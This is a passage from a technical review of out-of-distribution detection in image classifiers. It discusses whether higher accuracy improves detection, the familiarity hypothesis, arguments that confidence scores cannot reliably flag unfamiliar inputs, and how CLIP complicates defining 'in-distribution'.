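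Some safety engineers have adopted the proposal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, treats monitoring for model scope as an important refinement of OOD monitoring.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky nevertheless defend detecting new classes as a goal in itself, because a system that keeps learning has to detect when an input is new. Ahmed and Courville had given the example of biologists who photograph wildlife partly in the hope of finding undescribed species. In such work, novelty can matter even when the classifier's answer is right. Suppose a classifier that sorts insects from spiders is shown a spider of an unknown species and correctly labels it "spider". The biologist would want the picture flagged, but a monitor judged only by the errors it catches would lose credit for flagging it.

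## Whether the pursuit of accuracy helped or hindered detection

When Hendrycks and Gimpel replaced their CIFAR-10 network with a slightly more accurate one, the same detector's AUROC on noise rose from 84% to 97%. If better classifiers generally make better detectors, competition over test-set accuracy was also improving OOD detection, even while few people worked on it. There is evidence for this, but also evidence that training a network only to separate its known classes might discard information that a detector needs.

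### Better classifiers, better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting new classes. They trained small networks on some of a dataset's classes and held back the rest as unknowns. Across three methods and the standard open-set datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC at detecting the unknown ones. One might have expected the opposite, because the most accurate classifiers have adapted most closely to the known classes.

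Part of that figure probably comes from pooling the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from digits held out of training, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Accuracy and detection performance would therefore rise together across datasets even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any one of them.

The ImageNet test by Vaze and colleagues avoids this problem because it used the same images for every network. They tested published networks of several designs on two sets of 1,000 unfamiliar categories, an "easy" set far from the known classes in ImageNet's hierarchy and a "hard" set close to them. The correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 on both.

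Bitterwolf and colleagues later found familiar objects in two-fifths of the images in SSB-hard, the hard set. This contamination probably didn't create the correlation, because it penalizes networks that recognize the familiar objects, and those tend to be the more accurate ones.

Vaze and colleagues then used the correlation to improve maximum softmax probability. They trained the usual small network for longer, with a better learning-rate schedule, more varied alterations of the training images, and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. They also tried the maximum logit as the score. The table gives AUROC and includes ARPL+CS, a leading specialized method, for comparison. In the two mixed tests, the known classes come from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from CIFAR-100.

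| Dataset | Maximum softmax, as earlier papers reported it | Maximum softmax, better training | Maximum logit, better training | ARPL+CS, as published | ARPL+CS, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR, 10 unknown classes | 81.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
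| CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 78.2% | 82.5% |

The simple detector gained 15.6 points on average, 13.9 from better training and only 1.7 from changing the detection score. With the same training, ARPL+CS and the maximum logit performed almost equally well.

Earlier papers had in effect compared carefully trained new methods with a poorly trained baseline. Vaze and colleagues note that these papers often left out the classifier's accuracy, so readers couldn't tell how much of an improvement came from the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel had asked researchers to report that accuracy and to run the baseline on their own classifiers, and doing either would have exposed the problem.

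A good classifier was less reliable at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet. The network classified 78.8% of familiar images correctly, but its maximum logit had a detection AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, checked the correlation between accuracy and detection on 525 published classifiers. They measured each classifier's average confidence on 150 pictures from each of thousands of unfamiliar categories, sorted the categories by that confidence, and made eleven tests of increasing difficulty from other pictures of the same categories. Because each classifier had its own tests, a test set designed to fool one particular network couldn't distort the comparison. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance.

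Accuracy predicted average AUROC better than any other factor examined, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, however, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some of that fall is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the range of one measure narrows. But within the same group, how well a network's confidence separated its own right answers from its wrong ones predicted detection better than accuracy did, with a correlation between 0.54 and 0.77. Accuracy tables don't show this separation because they record only the number of mistakes.

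### Why calibration doesn't settle the matter

Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for their result. Training with the usual loss on unlimited data would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier. A network with lower test error is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong.

This explanation is less well supported than the finding it is meant to explain. Chuan Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017 that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, so higher accuracy does not reliably improve calibration. Even perfect calibration applies only to inputs from the known classes.

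Guo's result is also only modest evidence that the pursuit of accuracy hindered detection, because a network can become more overconfident on every image without much change in how its scores rank the images.

### Accuracy that doesn't carry over

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide better evidence of harm in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images, differing only in training method. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, with eight sets of OOD images.

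Detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50. Above that point the correlation was −0.08. Over the whole range it was 0.04, so accuracy was almost useless for predicting detection.

The decline is slight, and on average it is better described as no further benefit than as harm. The rise may not be caused by accuracy either, because the less accurate networks were mostly ones trained to resist adversarial images. That training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits, so the training itself could worsen detection.

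Some training techniques harmed detection more than the average suggests. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix on images with a patch pasted in from another. Both split the label between the two images' classes. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods, and a recent training recipe from the TorchVision software library, squeezed the network's features together and narrowed the range of its top logits. As a result, familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

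This needn't contradict the near-perfect correlation among Vaze's ResNets. Those networks presumably differed mainly in size, whereas Krumpl and colleagues held the size fixed and changed the training. Detection may well improve when accuracy comes from a larger network, but may not when it comes from training on blended images. Krumpl and colleagues also report that *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which Vaze and Han helped to write, found a negative correlation in large-scale tests. Those tests were part of work on training with outliers and used a narrow set of networks.

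The effect also depended on the detector. ReAct, which clips unusually strong activations, and SCALE, which rescales them, performed much worse on the more accurate networks, although SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks. Many detectors did best or nearly best on the ordinary ResNet-50, where their inventors had probably developed them. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one explained alone. Galil and colleagues had similarly found that using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability made detection worse for most of their networks but improved the best one by 10.6%.

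Krumpl's measurements also suggest why accuracy and AUROC so often rise together. The table separates familiar images the networks classified correctly from those they misclassified. The Gram detector checks statistics of the features at many layers.

| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified against OOD | AUROC, misclassified against OOD | AUROC, correctly classified against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
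| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| Gram | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

A detector's overall AUROC is the average of the two OOD columns, weighted by the network's accuracy. With the figures for maximum softmax probability, the overall AUROC would be 83.8% for a network that is 70% accurate and 86.1% for one that is 80% accurate. The detector gains these 2.3 points because there are fewer misclassified familiar images for it to reject by mistake. It is no better at separating either correctly classified or misclassified images from unfamiliar ones. The same increase in accuracy would not raise the Gram detector's AUROC.

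Some of the apparent benefit of accuracy therefore comes from how researchers score detectors. Scoring can't account for all of it, because AUROC within each group also rose and then dipped as accuracy increased.

### Detection that improves while accuracy stands still

Detection can also improve with little gain in accuracy. In 2019 Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika argued that pretraining a network on a large general dataset, before training it on the task itself, can improve its uncertainty estimates even where it adds little accuracy. Stanislav Fort and colleagues reported in 2021 that pretrained networks were better at difficult detection tasks. An accuracy table would not show such an improvement, so a researcher choosing between training methods by test error alone could discard the one that was better for detection.

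Galil and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by comparing pairs of networks that differed only in pretraining. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection improved detection, most of all on the easier tests, but distillation helped more on most of the harder ones. Distillation trains a network to reproduce another network's full set of probabilities, not just the correct label. From a picture of a wolf, the network therefore also learns that wolves look somewhat like huskies. Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation improves detection.

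The pretraining result has a flaw that is hard to avoid. The pretrained networks had already trained on the tests' unfamiliar categories, with labels, because those categories came from the full ImageNet collection. Vaze and colleagues made the same observation about a vision transformer that didn't fit their trend. Training on the "unknown" classes may explain part of the gain, and users wouldn't get that part if their unfamiliar inputs were truly new.

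### Features a classifier has no reason to learn

A network that separates cats from dogs has to learn what distinguishes them, such as the shape of the muzzle, but learning about wings wouldn't improve its accuracy. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that deep detectors therefore respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

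Suppose a network recognizes elephants by trunk, ears and gray skin, which add 5, 4 and 3 to the "elephant" logit. An ordinary elephant scores 12 and a bicycle scores about 0, so a detector that uses the maximum logit easily tells them apart. An elephant with wings also scores 12, so the detector treats it the same way as an ordinary elephant, although it is unlike anything in the training set. An ordinary elephant seen from behind, with only its skin visible, scores 3, so the detector may reject it.

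If the network had learned wings from birds, they might affect the result by raising the "bird" logit and slightly lowering the softmax confidence in "elephant", but the maximum logit would stay at 12. In a real case of the same kind, a strong network accepted a flying fox because of the oranges behind it.

The hypothesis fits several findings. Vaze and colleagues note that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, which is expected if they activate fewer learned features. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that scores sensitive to this length still performed well in large-scale tests, whereas Outlier Exposure, the best method on the standard benchmarks, performed poorly.

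Other support is weaker. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a network trained on MNIST rejected noise more easily than handwritten characters from other alphabets, which share more features with digits. But a detector that responded to new features would probably reject noise more easily too, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) tests the idea more directly. It argues that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose features are new. It proposes a method that also measures what the learned features leave unexplained in an image, and reports that this reduced missed anomalies.

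New classes that closely resemble known ones cause a related failure, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". Viceroy butterflies look much like monarchs, but only the monarch is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All of Galil's networks labeled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. A black line across the hind wing distinguishes the two, but a network that was never trained to separate them didn't need to learn that feature.

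The network may also learn a useful feature and then suppress it. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues argue that small weights in a trained network shrink features that don't help separate the known classes, even though those features could show that an object is new. Their detector uses the features both before and after this shrinking, and both contributed in their experiments. OpenMax, which their coauthor Boult had helped create ten years earlier, used only the logits, which come after the shrinking.

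Designers deliberately make image networks discard some information. They build the networks to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture, and they alter training images so that the networks learn to ignore other harmless changes, such as blur. This helps the networks generalize to out-of-distribution images, but when a network has learned to ignore blur, its confidence is not a reliable way to detect blurred images.

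### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They hold that using a classifier trained only on familiar data to detect unfamiliar data is flawed from the start, and that better scores can't repair it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart, and for nothing else.
2. The classifier may therefore never learn what distinguishes an unfamiliar input from a familiar one. If the two produce the same features, they also produce the same logits, and no score computed from either can separate them.
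3. Even when the network has learned useful features, these are mixed with many irrelevant ones, and nobody can pick them out reliably without examples of the unfamiliar inputs.
4. Doubt about which label is correct is different from doubt about whether any label is. A familiar input can cause much of the first kind, and an unfamiliar input very little.
5. So a distance in feature space shows whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score shows whether its label is in doubt. Neither shows whether the input came from the training distribution.

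One experiment showed that the features of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images can overlap. A network trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 was about 95% accurate. On images of dogs, which the network had never needed to distinguish from cats, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues estimated how well a perfect choice of score could perform for ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real user could do, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. It still made mistakes on the difficult sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that is too strong, because a nonlinear score such as the Mahalanobis score could in principle separate images that no linear classifier can.

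Their test of irrelevant features is more convincing. When they used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so using the information in the network required knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

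Further experiments tested whether confidence confuses doubt about which class an image belongs to with doubt about whether it belongs to any known class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so a network can reasonably be unsure which label is wanted. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the confidence-based scores was over 60%.

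In one of their text examples, a model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and was 96.3% accurate. Confidence scores then did no better than chance on another dataset, SNLI, accepting more than 95% of its examples. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so the change is a covariate shift. If the model answered those examples correctly, a user would probably want them accepted. The scores also accepted more than 92% of the examples from QNLI, which is harder to excuse because the task there is different, namely to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

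### How far the argument goes

The argument correctly explains why no such detector comes with a guarantee, but how often detectors fail depends on the network and its inputs. A classifier can separate three classes using very few features of an image. It needs many more to separate 1,000 classes, and an unfamiliar object has to match a known class on all the relevant ones to be accepted with confidence. On TinyImageNet, better training raised the AUROC of a plain confidence score from 57.7% to 82.7%, even though the classifier was still trained only to choose among known classes. Confidence is an indirect measure of whether an input is unfamiliar, but it can be useful if it is right often enough.

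Li and colleagues instead want methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution, but someone then has to specify that distribution, as Smyth did for antenna faults. An "anything else" class needs representative examples, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for self-driving cars, where each surprise is different. So classifiers are not the only methods that lack a guarantee.

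On difficult images, though, the evidence favors Li and colleagues. A score that accepts 60% of unfamiliar images is a poor safeguard, whatever its average on easier tests. Their explanation also accounts for why highly accurate networks still label viceroys as monarchs, which a simple faith in better classifiers does not explain.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on very large datasets weakens the claim that a network learns only what separates a few classes. Li and colleagues accept that such pretraining generally improves detection, because a model trained on broader data learns more features that might distinguish an unfamiliar input.

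The improvement is slow on difficult images. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of increasing size on ImageNet-OOD. The largest was a version of DINOv2, which learned from a vast collection of unlabeled images. Even with the help of the unfamiliar images, a linear classifier on its features had an AUROC below 95%. The best of six ordinary detectors did consistently worse. Choosing the relevant feature directions with the help of the unfamiliar images closed much of the gap, so larger models had not removed the problem of irrelevant features. An AUROC near 95% would satisfy many users, but nobody yet knows how to reach it without examples of the unfamiliar images.

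Existing detectors may also work poorly with vision transformers. Krumpl and colleagues observe that these models often detect OOD images less well than older networks despite higher accuracy, and suggest that researchers had unintentionally tuned their detection methods to the older designs.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, having trained it to match pictures from the web with their captions. A user gives it a list of class names, and it scores how well a picture fits each one, with no further training. The user can change what counts as familiar by editing the list. Galil and colleagues used CLIP this way to detect unfamiliar categories, and its best version outperformed 96% of the other models they tested. It did best on the easier half of their tests.

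CLIP lets users name the classes after training, which makes "in-distribution" harder to define. For a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, an airplane is missing from both the training data and the list of classes. If a user gives CLIP the classes "cat" and "dog", an airplane is missing only from the list, since CLIP has almost certainly trained on many pictures of airplanes. The usual definition compares an input with the distribution of the training data, so it counts the airplane as in-distribution even though, by the user's standard, CLIP should reject it.

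Researchers used to be able to control the training data so that test classes missing from the user's list were also new to the model. For their tests on bird species and models of cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues avoided the customary pretraining on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes, and started from a network trained on photographs of places. Nobody can take that precaution with a model trained on much of the public web. A test made from public photographs then mostly measures whether the model can detect that an object isn't on the user's list. It gives much less evidence about how the model would respond to an object that nobody had photographed before the model was trained.
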